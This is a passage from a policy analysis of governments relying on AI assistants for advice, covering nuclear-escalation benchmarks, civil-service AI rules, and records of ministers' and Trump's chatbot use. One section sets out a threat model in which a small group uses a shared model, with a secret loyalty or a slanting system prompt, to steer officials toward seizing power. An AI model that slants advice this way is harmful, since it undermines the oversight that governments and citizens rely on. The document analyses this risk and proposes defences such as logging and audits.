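The same model often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An aide who asks only once could easily mistake one answer for the model's consistent recommendation. The average rate of nuclear options was also higher when the model advised North Korea (31%) than when it advised the United States (10%). The researchers don't call this a bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

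Neither benchmark shows what a ministry would receive in practice, because officials don't usually ask multiple-choice questions. When the researchers added a "none of the above" choice to a small sample of the nuclear prompts, the models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and 39% of the others, often to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. There was also no panel of human experts for comparison, so nobody knows whether 8% or 23% is closer to what diplomats would advise.

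An official who picks a supplier for its price may also be choosing, without knowing it, how aggressive the advice will be. A foreign ministry could run its own scenarios through each product before signing a contract and again after each update.

Some biases would remain whichever supplier an office chose. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), models acted differently in simulated crises but mostly gave similar justifications, such as stability and cooperation, and rarely cited the balance of power. Such reasoning may be decent guidance for foreign policy, but it is poorly suited to predicting an opponent who thinks mainly about power. In *Geopolitical alignment* (2026), most models rated an identical policy differently depending on which foreign state supposedly supported it. An aide can deal with this fairly easily by leaving the country's name out of the question.

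### How shared advice could help a small group

Forethought argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, and thinks heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies are most likely to try. Much of the argument is about machines that replace soldiers and officials. But Forethought also warns that a few insiders could have exclusive access to superhuman strategic planning and persuasion, which is closer to what an adviser provides.

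The argument would apply to officials' assistants roughly as follows. A group gains control of a model that many offices use, perhaps by running the supplier or the government's own AI platform. It slants a few answers, such as those on whom to appoint as auditor or whether to extend an emergency power, and leaves nearly all the others alone. Each decision made in the group's favor removes someone who could have stopped the next one.

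Even dictators rely on civil servants, who can refuse orders, and advice also offers a way around that refusal. An official who would refuse an improper order might willingly do the same thing after reading a well-argued page in favour of it, because nobody gave an order. A model with a secret loyalty would suit this purpose, but an ordinary model with a suitable system prompt might be enough.

No known case fits this description, and every step could fail. The group would have to predict which decisions will matter, and a slanted answer would only make an official somewhat more likely to choose one option. If a plan needs five separate decisions and slanted advice raises the chance of each from 50% to 70%, the chance of getting all five rises from about 3% to 17%. That is a large increase, but the plan would still probably fail.

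*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that could happen without anyone plotting it. The paper argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, labour and willing cooperation. If AI supplies more of these, states have less reason to listen to citizens, much as governments funded by oil revenue can ignore taxpayers. Politicians would still formally make the decisions, but would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. Anyone reviewing the resulting laws might need more AI to understand them. A state that kept people in charge of every step could fall behind its rivals, so few states would want to be the first to do so.

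Only the part about advice resembles what happens in offices today. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This objection is reasonable against the claim that states will stop needing their citizens, but weaker against the claim about advice, since legislators could come to depend on current models even if the models never improved.

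### What stands in the way

Officials also have human advisers, some of whom want a given proposal to fail. If a slanted paper reaches the health minister, the Treasury has good reason to challenge it. This scrutiny is a good safeguard for expensive or contested decisions, provided that Treasury officials do some of their own reading. It offers little protection on technical rules that no other department cares about, and a company that wanted to influence policy quietly would probably start with those.

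Opposition parties, courts and journalists are harder to capture because they don't depend on the government's briefing papers. When South Korea's president cited Gemini, his opponents soon published contrary answers from the same product. A group that used slanted advice to dismantle public checks would have to do it in view of these outsiders, which is the best reason to doubt that advice alone could deliver a coup. Outsiders can do much less about secret decisions, such as a military operation, because they find out afterwards. Their scrutiny also doesn't fully answer the concern raised by Kulveit and colleagues, because critics who ask similar assistants may overlook the same things as the government.

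Competition between suppliers is a strong safeguard against one company steering a whole government, as long as offices use different models. It offers little protection against shared mistakes, because evidence shows that different models' errors are correlated.

A supplier that sells to banks and hospitals as well as ministries could also lose far more from one proven case of slanted advice than it would gain from any favourable regulation. But the deterrent depends on the chance of exposure too. If exposure would cost $5 billion and the chance is 1%, the expected cost is only $50 million. Grok's public failures did not stop the US government from expanding its use of Grok, so the penalty may be smaller than suggested above. A supplier faces almost no penalty if the customer wants the slant.

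The last objection is that governments have always relied on a few sources, and democracies have survived. Many newspapers print the same news agency's reports, a few consultancies advise many ministries, and one chief of staff may control everything a president reads. This is a fair reply to the claim that concentration by itself leads to disaster, but these older sources are easier to check than an AI assistant. Everyone can read the news agency's report, a consultancy puts its name on its advice, and a president can question or fire a chief of staff. An assistant answers each official privately, and could give two officials different answers without either finding out.

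Human advisers aren't independent either. Civil servants who went to the same universities and read the same newspapers also make some of the same mistakes, and nobody knows whether the correlation between their errors, r, is closer to 0.1 or to 0.6. A government could find out by giving 40 policy teams the same forecasting questions with known answers, letting half of the teams use an assistant, and comparing how much the errors overlap in each half. If the errors were just as correlated among the teams without an assistant, shared models would have reduced the independence of the government's advice by less than the formula suggests.

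## Rules for ministers' and civil servants' use

Governments can also limit an assistant's influence through rules for their staff, such as a ban on using it for certain tasks or a duty to check its answers. Most current rules are written for civil servants and deal with leaks and mistakes. It is often unclear whether ministers have to follow them.

### What force the rules have

The UK Government (2025) published its AI Playbook on 10 February 2025. The Playbook contains ten principles for departments and other public bodies, and it replaced a narrower framework from January 2024. It is guidance, but it also explains binding laws, such as data protection law. Newer web pages "complement and update" it, according to the UK Government's *How-tos and resources*, but several, including those on security and legal concerns, were still drafts in July 2026.

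Other rules can give such guidance more force. Government Communications, the civil service's communications profession, expects its staff to use generative AI in line with the Civil Service Code. The Code is part of a civil servant's terms of employment, so serious misuse could become a disciplinary matter.

Ireland's guidelines of May 2025 are also advisory, and departments write their own policies based on them. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) sets mandatory requirements for departments and agencies, but exempts the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies. An Australian equivalent of the false report on the Chinese ship would therefore probably fall outside the policy.

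| Rules | Date | Force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Playbook | 10 February 2025 | Guidance | Current, with some newer pages in draft |
| UK advice on everyday use of AI | September 2026 | Guidance | Revised by 1 October; similar pages under review |
| Irish guidelines | May 2025 | Guidance for departments' own policies | Current |
| Australian policy, version 2.0 | 15 December 2025 | Mandatory for most departments and agencies | Last requirements start this month |

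### Approved tools and permitted data

The Irish guidelines recommend "that access is restricted by default to GenAI tools and platforms", with exceptions only for an approved business case. Sanchez-Graells, in *GenAI in the public sector*, quotes this clause and notes that a Dutch ministry has a similar one. Before staff get access, a department should assess the risks, write a usage policy and teach staff to use the tools safely.

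When a department blocks most tools, its staff will mainly use the one it approves. According to eolas Magazine, one Irish department made Microsoft's Copilot Chat its preferred chatbot because it keeps the department's data private and out of model training. Staff can use another tool only if a risk assessment finds similar protection. In Britain, *Using AI for analysis in GOV.UK* names Google's Gemini as the approved option for analysts of the government's website because Google has agreed not to keep their data.

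These are sensible reasons for choosing a tool, but they concern where the data goes, not whether the answers are sound or biased. They also lead a whole office to use one company's product.

Data rules limit what staff can type into a chatbot. The UK Government's 2023 *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI*, which has since been replaced, barred anything that "reveals the intent of government". For example, staff could not use a public chatbot to write a paper on a policy change, because the prompt would disclose the change. Jakob Ohlsson raised the same objection to the Swedish prime minister's use of ChatGPT. A strict reading of the British rule would have prevented many requests for a second opinion.

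Australia bases its rules on security labels. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* lets staff enter information marked OFFICIAL into public tools if their own agency allows it, but never information marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above. The Department of Finance's internal guidance of March and April 2026 also determines which tool staff may use by the classification of the data, not the task, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*.

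Rules based on how sensitive the information is work well against leaks, but they are a poor way to judge how much a chatbot could influence a decision. If the evidence on a drinks tax is all public, an official could paste the whole file into a public chatbot and ask what the minister should do. The same official could not ask it to alphabetise a sensitive list of home phone numbers, although the answer would influence nobody.

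### Checking and disclosure

Irish staff remain "100 per cent responsible for all outputs", and several officials review AI-generated content before publication where appropriate, according to *Artificial intelligence to be used in drafting Government department documents* (Hilliard, 2025). This review may be less effective than it seems. If three officials each have an independent 60% chance of spotting a mistake, all three will miss it only 6.4% of the time (0.4³). However, they will all miss a mistake that is visible only in the original source if none of them opens it.

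The old British guidance gave more practical instructions. Staff had to verify every fact with another reliable source and could not use AI as their only source on a topic. When they summarised an article, they had to consider whether the summary left out key information. This check would help keep caveats such as the warning about shoppers who left the city to buy drinks.

The Playbook is more general. It requires people to validate "any high-risk decisions influenced by AI", which could include a minister's decision based on an AI-drafted submission. However, most of its advice is for teams that build or buy AI systems, and a policy official with a deadline may not realise that it could apply to a routine submission.

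The 2023 guidance also required staff to cite the chatbot in a footnote, even if they had made minor changes to its text, so a minister who saw the footnote would know which paragraph to question. The Playbook's main disclosure duty is to the public. Central departments must publish details of the algorithmic tools they use in decision-making, and people should be able to tell when a reply they receive is automated. In Ireland, public bodies should likewise be upfront with end-users about AI, according to PRII's *New AI guidelines for public service* (2025). A minister may therefore not know that an assistant wrote part of a document, even if the public can find out that the department uses one.

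### Forbidden tasks

In August 2026, Irish government departments said that civil servants could use certain AI tools but were banned from using them to generate answers for the media or for TDs, the members of the lower house of parliament (Hosford, 2026, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*). The departments were describing their own staff, so their statements are good evidence of the rule but weak evidence that everyone follows it.

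The ban makes sense because TDs use these questions to hold ministers to account, and an invented figure in an answer would mislead parliament. But an official who asks an assistant to summarise the file and then writes the answer without its help may comply with the ban, even though the assistant chose the facts.

In 2025, the Irish Department of Finance advised against using generative AI for parliamentary questions or "in designing or drafting policy", according to The Irish Times' *Government departments and agencies take mixed approach to AI, survey finds* (2025). This would stop a policy team from using an assistant to draft a submission on a drinks tax. Yet The Journal's *AI can be used to create drafts of government reports* (2025) reports that national guidelines from the same month list summaries and draft reports among the acceptable uses. An Irish official who changes departments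 may therefore find that the new department forbids a use of AI that was routine in their previous job.

Britain's Playbook advises against fully automated decisions on significant matters, such as someone's health or safety, and against using AI "on its own" in high-risk areas. Neither restriction covers a minister who reads an assistant's recommendation and signs it, because a person makes the decision.

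### The British minister's rewrite

In late September 2026 the British government published draft advice on everyday AI use, which attracted attention mainly for the point that staff need not thank chatbots (see, for example, Haslam, 2026, *UK government tells staff to stop thanking AI chatbots*). To save energy and money, staff were to consider whether a spreadsheet or search engine could do the job, use AI only when necessary, choose smaller models and write as few prompts as possible.

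Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, ordered a revision within days. He said encouraging adoption mattered too, and that officials were reviewing similar pages. Under the new version, staff are responsible for "any content or decisions" they make using AI, must check for inaccuracies, bias or unfairness, and should use their department's systems for government work (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*). The draft already included the duty to check for errors and bias, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, so the main change was to remove the discouragement.

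Simple remedies for sycophancy, such as asking for the opposing case, take extra prompts. The question about search engines is still worth asking, because a page of search results shows an official several sources that may disagree, whereas an assistant often combines them into one answer.

A paper for an Irish cabinet committee in November 2026 also argued for wider use, describing AI as a catalyst to rethink how government operates, according to The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026). The August bans may be difficult to keep if ministers accept that advice.

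### Whether ministers have to follow the rules

After New Scientist reported on Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history in March 2025, somebody asked the Scottish Government what guidance about ChatGPT it had since sent to officials and ministers. The Scottish Government (2025) replied in April that it had sent none, and that its existing guidance was available to "all staff". The reply covers only about a month, and it leaves unclear whether the existing guidance binds ministers, who can presumably read it but are not staff in the ordinary sense.

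Villegas (2025) reports in *Scottish civil servants told not to discuss policy with ChatGPT* that the guidance warned civil servants against sharing details of government policy with chatbots. Ministers usually know more about unannounced policy than most of those civil servants.

The Australian guidance on public chatbots is similarly unclear about whether it covers ministers. It is for "all Australian Government personnel working with government information", including employees, contractors and consultants, according to Australian Government Architecture, a government site for technology standards. Ministers work with government information, but all the examples are people the government hires. Britain's Playbook calls for "decision makers" to learn about AI's risks but doesn't specify whether this includes elected ones.

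Whether civil service rules cover political advisers depends on the country. In Britain, special advisers are temporary civil servants, so rules for civil servants would normally apply to them. Australian ministers employ their advisers under a different law from the one that covers public servants, so public service rules do not automatically apply to those advisers.

Dublin's city council bars its staff from using free chatbots, which its guidelines describe as a "significant risk". Yet it gave its elected councillors a training seminar on the free version of ChatGPT, according to Dublin Inquirer's *While council staff are barred from using free AI chatbots*. The training was useful because councillors need to write to constituents and may have no paid tool. But councillors can give a free chatbot the same confidential papers that staff are not allowed to enter.

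Civil servants are badly placed to close this gap because they work for the ministers they would be restricting. Narayan, for example, needed only a few days to change advice he disliked. A prime minister could close the gap more easily by amending the ministers' code of conduct so that their department's AI rules also apply to them.

Even that would leave out much private use. Britain's revised advice directs government work to departmental systems, which should rule out pasting a submission into a personal account. But a minister who asks a chatbot at home whether drinks taxes reduce obesity enters no government information and so breaks none of the data rules above, although the answer may influence the minister more than any official briefing paper.

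### The CRAFT principles

Official rules mostly treat each use of AI separately, but an office can become dependent on an assistant through thousands of individually harmless uses. In their CRAFT principles of July 2026, Fourie and colleagues warn that policymakers who rely on models to gather information, analyse it and draft documents may become worse at doing these things themselves. The five principles are a proposal from researchers and have no legal force.

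| CRAFT principle | What it requires | Closest official rule | What the official rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Stay able to do the work without the model, and choose tools deliberately | Ireland's block by default | Keeping staff in practice |
| Rigour | Check the output against original sources | Britain's duty to check for inaccuracies | How to check |
| Accountability | Name a person who answers for each decision the model contributed to | Australia's named owner for each use of AI | Individual decisions |
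| Fairness | Find groups and views the model neglects, and consult other sources | Britain's duty to check for bias or unfairness | Where to look for what is missing |
| Transparency | Disclose more when the model contributes more of the substance | Britain's old footnote rule | Any difference between polishing and advising |

Control goes furthest beyond the official rules. A department could apply it by having every policy official write one submission in five without an assistant. This would take some extra time, but it would show managers which officials can no longer do the work unaided. It would also better prepare staff for a sudden loss of service, such as American agencies' loss of Claude in 2026.

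The transparency principle is more practical than requiring staff to always disclose AI use, because ministers will stop reading a notice that appears on every paper. Under CRAFT, an official who used an assistant to correct grammar would disclose little, while one who took a policy option from it would have to say so. Cases in between are awkward, such as the prime minister's aide who asked ChatGPT to make a speech "a little more emotive", since stronger wording can change a claim.

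Fourie and colleagues followed their own advice by disclosing that a model had helped collect and synthesise their sources, written the first draft of a summary table and helped with the final edit. A minister would learn far more from a note like that than from "AI was used in preparing this paper".

Nobody has yet tested whether offices that adopt the proposed principles make better decisions or depend less on AI assistants. A duty to name someone responsible for each decision could become a formality, because a minister already answers for the whole department. It would work better if the named person had read the sources and had to attend the meeting where the minister decides.

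### Compliance and unapproved use

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* warns that restrictive policies cause "significant shadow usage", meaning that staff use AI tools without their employer's oversight. This is plausible, and one congressional aide's personal Claude account is an example. But the agency was arguing for wider access, and its warning does not measure how common such use is.

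Departments may not know how staff use even the approved tools. The Irish department that chose Copilot Chat does not record exactly what individual staff use generative AI for. That protects their privacy but makes a ban on a particular task hard to enforce. Awareness of the rules may also be low, as it was among the congressional staff who spoke to the Washington Post.

Users in the Department for Business and Trade's pilot often spent less time checking than they would have without Copilot. This does not prove that they breached their duty to check, but it suggests that holding staff responsible does not by itself make them check more.

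A government could estimate unapproved use without asking anyone to confess. Each official privately flips a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes", and those who get tails answer truthfully whether they used an unapproved chatbot for work last month. No single "yes" reveals anything. If 60% of all answers are "yes", the estimated share of users is:

(0.60 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 20%

A survey of 1,000 officials has a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is small enough to show whether the problem is rare or common. Repeating the survey after a new restriction would test the Australian agency's claim that restrictions lead officials to hide their use.

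### How much of the channel the rules cover

The rules limit reach more than they limit the other four conditions for a concentrated channel of influence. Ireland's ban prevents assistants from writing some answers, and its default block keeps some tools out of offices. But the British and Irish governments also want AI to be used more, so reach will probably grow.

Checking reduces the effect of false statements but does little about a one-sided selection of accurate facts. None of the clauses above requires officials to write down their own view before consulting an assistant, or to ask it for the opposing case, though both would take only a few minutes.

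The rules largely leave control to the suppliers. Mallesons' *Not sensitive?* describes one exception, an Australian requirement that some providers of public tools undergo a risk assessment for foreign ownership, control or influence. The assessment could identify a supplier that a foreign state might pressure, but it would not reveal a slant that a trusted company had put into its model. The US guidance on "woke AI" comes closer to revealing one, since agencies can ask vendors about system prompts and bias tests, but it also lets the government pressure vendors itself.

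Britain's Playbook thanks Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft among its contributors. It makes sense to consult companies that know the technology, but they have little reason to suggest rules limiting suppliers' influence.

Rules on approved tools can further concentrate officials' AI use in a few products, because the easiest way to keep data safe is to put everyone on one secure product. CRAFT's advice to choose the model deliberately would help only if departments considered what other departments had chosen.

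Australia's policy could improve weak oversight of government AI use. Each agency must keep a register of the AI uses that fall within the policy and share it with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months, according to the APS Academy, which trains Australian public servants. If the entries named the underlying models, the Digital Transformation Agency could count how many departments relied on each one.

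The register may miss the uses that matter most here, such as an assistant that prepares half of a minister's reading. According to ACS (2025), Australia's professional body for technology workers, the policy covers a use if its failure or misuse could cause "more than insignificant" harm. A department could reasonably decide that summarising papers does not meet that threshold, because each summary is a small matter and someone checks it.

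## Records, disclosure and outside scrutiny

Nobody can check how an assistant influenced a decision unless somebody has kept the conversation. In Britain, Ireland and the United States, a minister's or president's chat with an assistant about official work may count as an official record, much as an email would. Outsiders can then try to obtain it if they know it exists and nobody has deleted it.

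### How Peter Kyle's chats became public

Peter Kyle's log was released in response to a second request. The first, made on 14 January 2025, was for his entire ChatGPT history, as the file that OpenAI lets users export from their accounts. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *FOI2025-00038* (2025) reproduces the requester's argument that no exemption should apply, even if Kyle owned the account personally, because he had publicly said he used ChatGPT as technology secretary. The department refused the request on 11 February.

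The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology refused the earlier request because the history mixed personal and official conversations, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *FOI act could cover use of AI tools* (2025), which names New Scientist magazine as the requester. A narrower request followed the same day, for a plain text copy of the prompts and responses from Kyle's work as secretary of state. The department released these on 11 March, according to its *FOI2025-00120* (2025).

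The requester was therefore right that a minister's official chats can be open to the public, but wrong that this made the whole account public. Somebody had to separate the official chats from the personal ones, and outsiders had no way to check the result. If a minister asks about small businesses on a Sunday evening out of curiosity, the chat could reasonably be labelled official or personal. A separate account for official work would avoid most of these disputes.

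Narrowing the request probably also deprived the public of some useful information. The published log does not show when each message was sent or which model answered. A ChatGPT export usually includes both details, but a plain text copy of the prompts and responses need not.

The release does not require other departments to publish their ministers' chats. British law lets a department withhold information about policy that ministers are still developing, if the public interest favours secrecy. This exemption could cover a chat about whether to put a drinks tax in next month's budget, unlike Kyle's questions about podcasts and antimatter.

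Ireland has no specific guidance on requests for officials' ChatGPT records. In a note on their firm's website, which the Law Society of Ireland reported, lawyers at Mason Hayes & Curran argued that the existing rules on personal devices and email accounts could apply. Those rules cover a record, wherever it is stored, if it relates to a public body's work and the body has a legal right to obtain it. The lawyers think this could include chats that "inform" work as well as chats that generate text for it. Chats that inform work matter because an assistant can change an official's view without supplying any text for the final paper.

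The legal right to obtain the record could be the harder test to meet. A department can include that right in its contract with a supplier, but it has no contract covering a minister's personal account, so it may have to rely on the minister to hand over the chats.

### The demand for Trump's chats

Congress passed the Presidential Records Act in 1978, after the Watergate scandal, to make a president's official papers public property. On 28 October 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House committees that oversee the courts and the executive branch, wrote to Donald Trump that the Act also covers his conversations with chatbots.

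The Presidential Records Act covers material that the president, his immediate staff or his advisory offices create or receive in activities related to his official or ceremonial duties. In the letter from House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), Raskin and Garcia say this includes AI prompts and answers, and they name Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. Their reading seems right for a question about capturing a foreign leader, because the president creates the prompt and receives the answer. It is less clear whether the Act covers Trump's questions about his legacy, since it excludes purely private records. If Elon Musk typed what Trump said, the only copy might be in Musk's account.

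One of Raskin and Garcia's three concerns was that Trump had consulted an error-prone technology, but not Congress, before using force. They cited the false report on the Chinese ship, and a Bloomberg investigation that partly blamed "overreliance on artificial-intelligence technology" for an American strike on an Iranian school that killed at least 123 children. Both cases are reasons to worry about military AI in general, but, as The Korea Times points out, neither establishes that Grok played any part.

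They also worried about security, because Trump had reportedly discussed a future operation with Grok, a chatbot whose owner has large business interests in China, an ally of the Venezuelan leader Trump was asking about. They noted that prosecutors had separately charged a soldier with using classified information to bet on that leader's removal. The security risk comes from sharing plans with the chatbot, so it exists even if Grok's advice was excellent.

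The remaining concern was that a chatbot's designers could manipulate its answers for commercial, political or personal reasons. Raskin and Garcia cited Grok's public failures as evidence, such as its praise of Hitler, which show that changes made at the company can alter the chatbot's answers. They had no evidence that anyone had altered an answer to Trump. The chat records might contain some, which is a good reason to keep them.

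Ranking Members Robert Garcia and Jamie Raskin asked for a closed-door briefing by 5 p.m. on 11 November, according to the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Ranking Members Robert Garcia and Jamie Raskin Demand White House Preserve Trump’s* (2026). The briefing was to cover Trump's use of chatbots and how the White House preserves, secures and monitors the conversations. They also wanted to know what limits applied to classified information and whether outside companies could see the chats.

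A White House official told Politico, "The White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law" (The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*). No public sign emerged in the following weeks that the briefing took place. As members of the minority, Raskin and Garcia could not compel a response. Cortellessa reported that they would be in line to chair their committees if Democrats won the House in the November elections, and committee chairs can usually issue subpoenas.

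### What the White House has to keep

The official's reply that the White House keeps "all required records" leaves open whether it keeps Trump's chats, because the administration disputes what the law requires. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal opinions to the executive branch, concluded that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional and that Trump need not comply with it. Someone who accepts that opinion could truthfully give the same reply even if the White House had kept none of the chats.

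Historians and transparency groups sued, and on 20 May Judge John Bates found the Act "likely constitutional", according to CBS News' *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law*. He also found that the White House's new guidance on records probably broke the Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). His order requires most White House staff to follow the Act but does not cover Trump or Vice President JD Vance.

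Bates explained that a court generally may not give a president orders about his official duties. But staff must keep any record the president creates and passes to them, The Daily Record (2026) reports. If Trump questions Grok alone on his own phone, no staff member has a copy, so the order does not require anyone to keep the chat. If he asks an aide to print the answer, the aide has to preserve it. The Act may still require Trump to keep the chat himself, but this order does not enforce that duty.

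Official records may also be lost when staff use chatbots through private accounts. The order by Bates (2026), in *Freedom of the Press Foundation et al. v. Donald Trump et al*, requires staff who use a private messaging account for official business to copy each message to an official account, at the time or within 20 days. It mentions Signal, WhatsApp and other text or instant messaging services, but not chatbots. A lawyer could argue that the rule covers only messages between people. The general duty to preserve official records would still apply to an aide's official chats in a personal Claude account, but without a copy, the White House might not know they existed.

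The administration appealed. On 16 October, judges on the federal appeals court in Washington pressed the administration's lawyer to identify any limit on a president's power over his own work documents, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records* (Hallas, 2026) also described hard questioning. The court does not appear to have ruled by the end of November.

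Even if Trump loses, people generally can't request a president's records until five years after he leaves office, and he can restrict some kinds for up to 12 years. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so requests could begin in 2034, but some records could stay restricted until 2041. He can restrict confidential exchanges with his advisers, and the courts may have to decide whether a chatbot counts as an adviser.

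### Candour, privacy and security

The usual argument for secrecy is that advisers speak more frankly in private. A civil servant who expects to see her memo in a newspaper may leave out the fact that the minister's favourite policy failed elsewhere. This argument is weaker for an AI assistant's answers, because the assistant has no career to protect, but it still applies to the minister's questions. Kyle asked what digital inclusion means. That is a reasonable question for a new minister, but one who fears ridicule may ask it from a personal account or not at all.

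In the appeal, 25 former senior national security officials, who had served presidents of both parties, told the court that the Presidential Records Act does not discourage candid advice. American Oversight, one of the groups that sued, summarises their brief in *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026). Officials who gave frank advice may not know what their colleagues held back. They were also describing records that stay closed for years, whereas Kyle's department released his chats within a month of the second request. Their experience therefore supports keeping every chat better than it supports publishing each one quickly.

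The former officials also argued for keeping records because a new president needs the previous one's files, including notes of conversations with foreign leaders that often exist nowhere else. If a president used a chatbot to work out an offer to another country, the chat might be the best surviving explanation of what he meant.

A complete log would also be worth stealing, because a year of prompts from the whole cabinet would give a foreign intelligence service a fairly good picture of the government's plans. A government should therefore keep the log on its own secure systems and limit access to a few people. But the supplier of a commercial chatbot may already have the same conversations, so refusing to keep a government copy does not remove the risk.

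Civil servants can also reasonably object to logs of their AI use, because managers could use the logs to monitor them. An official who knows her boss can read her prompts will probably avoid asking basic questions, as an embarrassed minister would. The people who check the logs should not be those who decide on promotions.

### Registers that leave out the model

Chat records show how one person used an assistant, but outsiders who want to know which assistants a government uses mostly depend on what departments publish. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a shared form for describing their algorithmic tools. A count of the departments that rely on OpenAI based on these records could be incomplete, because some records, such as the one for the Cabinet Office's Assist, name no major AI developer.

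Australian agencies publish statements about how they use AI. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Industry, Science and Resources* follows that department's statement. The department says it uses AI for "policy analysis, briefing preparation, and advice to government", and for preparing draft recommendations. It also says staff treat the output as a draft or a starting point, "not for decision-making". But a draft recommendation is meant to inform a decision, and a minister may simply accept it.

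The text of that statement changed five times between November 2025 and August 2026. Two changes shortened it by only 6 and 16 characters, while the last added 5,747. The department promises to review the statement at least once a year and to update it when its use of AI changes. This schedule is sensible for describing kinds of use, but suppliers change their models far more often, and readers can't tell from a category such as "briefing preparation" which model prepared the briefing.

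A central list would not need to reveal secrets. For each tool, a department could enter the developer, the model version, the number of regular users and whether they use it to prepare advice, then update the entry whenever the version changed. Parliament could then see, for example, that 14 of 20 ministries used the same model to prepare advice. The security services could keep a separate list for their own oversight bodies.

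### What a log would need to reveal steering

Suppose a health minister asks an assistant whether to tax sugary drinks, and it recommends a voluntary agreement with manufacturers. If somebody suspects a year later that the assistant's supplier favours voluntary agreements, an investigator would need more than the question and the answer to check.

| Part of the log | What an investigator could check | In Kyle's published log? |
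|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with earlier messages, files and anything the assistant remembers about the user | Whether the minister asked a leading question | Questions only |
| Complete answer | What the minister read, and what was missing | Yes |
| Date and exact model version | Whether the advice changed after an update | No |
| System prompt | Whether the operator had told the assistant what to favour | No |
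| Search queries and retrieved documents | Whether the slant came from a source | No |
| Settings and access to the same version | Whether the assistant usually gives this answer | No |

With these records, the investigator can remove one possible cause at a time. She runs the question again without the minister's earlier messages, then without the system prompt, then with different documents. If the recommendation disappears when she removes a report from a soft drinks company, the report probably caused it. If the recommendation stays the same after all these changes, the model is the likely source, and she can compare its answer with those of other companies' models and with the evidence.

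Each step needs many runs, because answers vary by chance. Suppose she asks the question 20 times with the minister's account details and 20 times anonymously, and the assistant recommends the voluntary agreement 14 times with the details and 6 times without them. If the assistant treats both cases the same and recommends the agreement half the time, a gap of eight or more would appear in only about 2% of such tests. Such a gap would justify a closer look, but not an accusation. Someone who tested 50 questions this way could expect about one false alarm, so she should repeat any suspicious result with fresh runs.

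Rerunning the question is the hardest part to guarantee, because suppliers retire old models and a government cannot recreate a model from its answers. The government could require the supplier, by contract, to keep each version available for a few years after ministers stop using it. If a model's weights are public, the government can save its own copy.

System prompts are also awkward to record, because suppliers may regard them as trade secrets. The log could instead store a hash, a short code that software calculates from a text and that changes if anyone alters the text. An investigator who later obtains the prompt can recalculate the hash to check that the text is the same. This would have been useful with Grok, whose published prompt history lacked an instruction that xAI later blamed for Grok's behaviour. The hash cannot prove that the supplier used that prompt to produce the answer,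 so the government would do better to run the software itself where it can.

Storage is not much of an obstacle to logging officials' exchanges with AI assistants. If 100,000 officials each have ten exchanges a day, and each exchange with its documents takes up 100 kilobytes, the log grows by 100 gigabytes a day. Over 225 working days that is 22.5 terabytes, which would fit on a couple of large hard drives.

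The log should also identify the paper or decision that each answer contributed to. Otherwise, an investigator might prove that an assistant was slanted without knowing whether the slant had any effect. Even a perfect log would not show what the minister was thinking, and it might contain a secretly disloyal answer that nobody notices. But people could go back and check it once they had a reason to be suspicious, which they cannot do with a deleted chat.

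### Who could check it

A department can check its own log most easily, but it has little incentive to discover that its minister relied on bad advice, and the supplier, which knows the system best, has even less. National audit offices are better placed because they already examine government papers and report to legislators. Britain's National Audit Office could choose a sample of ministerial decisions each year, without warning, and ask for the full record of any assistant that contributed to them.

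Auditors would need technical help to rerun the questions. In Britain they could get it from the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The institute is part of the department that Kyle ran, so the auditors should choose the cases and publish the findings themselves.

American agencies have inspectors general, the officials whom three senators asked to investigate the ship report. They could audit chat logs similarly. The White House has no inspector general, and the National Archives preserves a president's records but does not judge the advice in them. Realistically, only congressional committees with subpoena power and, much later, historians could audit the president's own chats.
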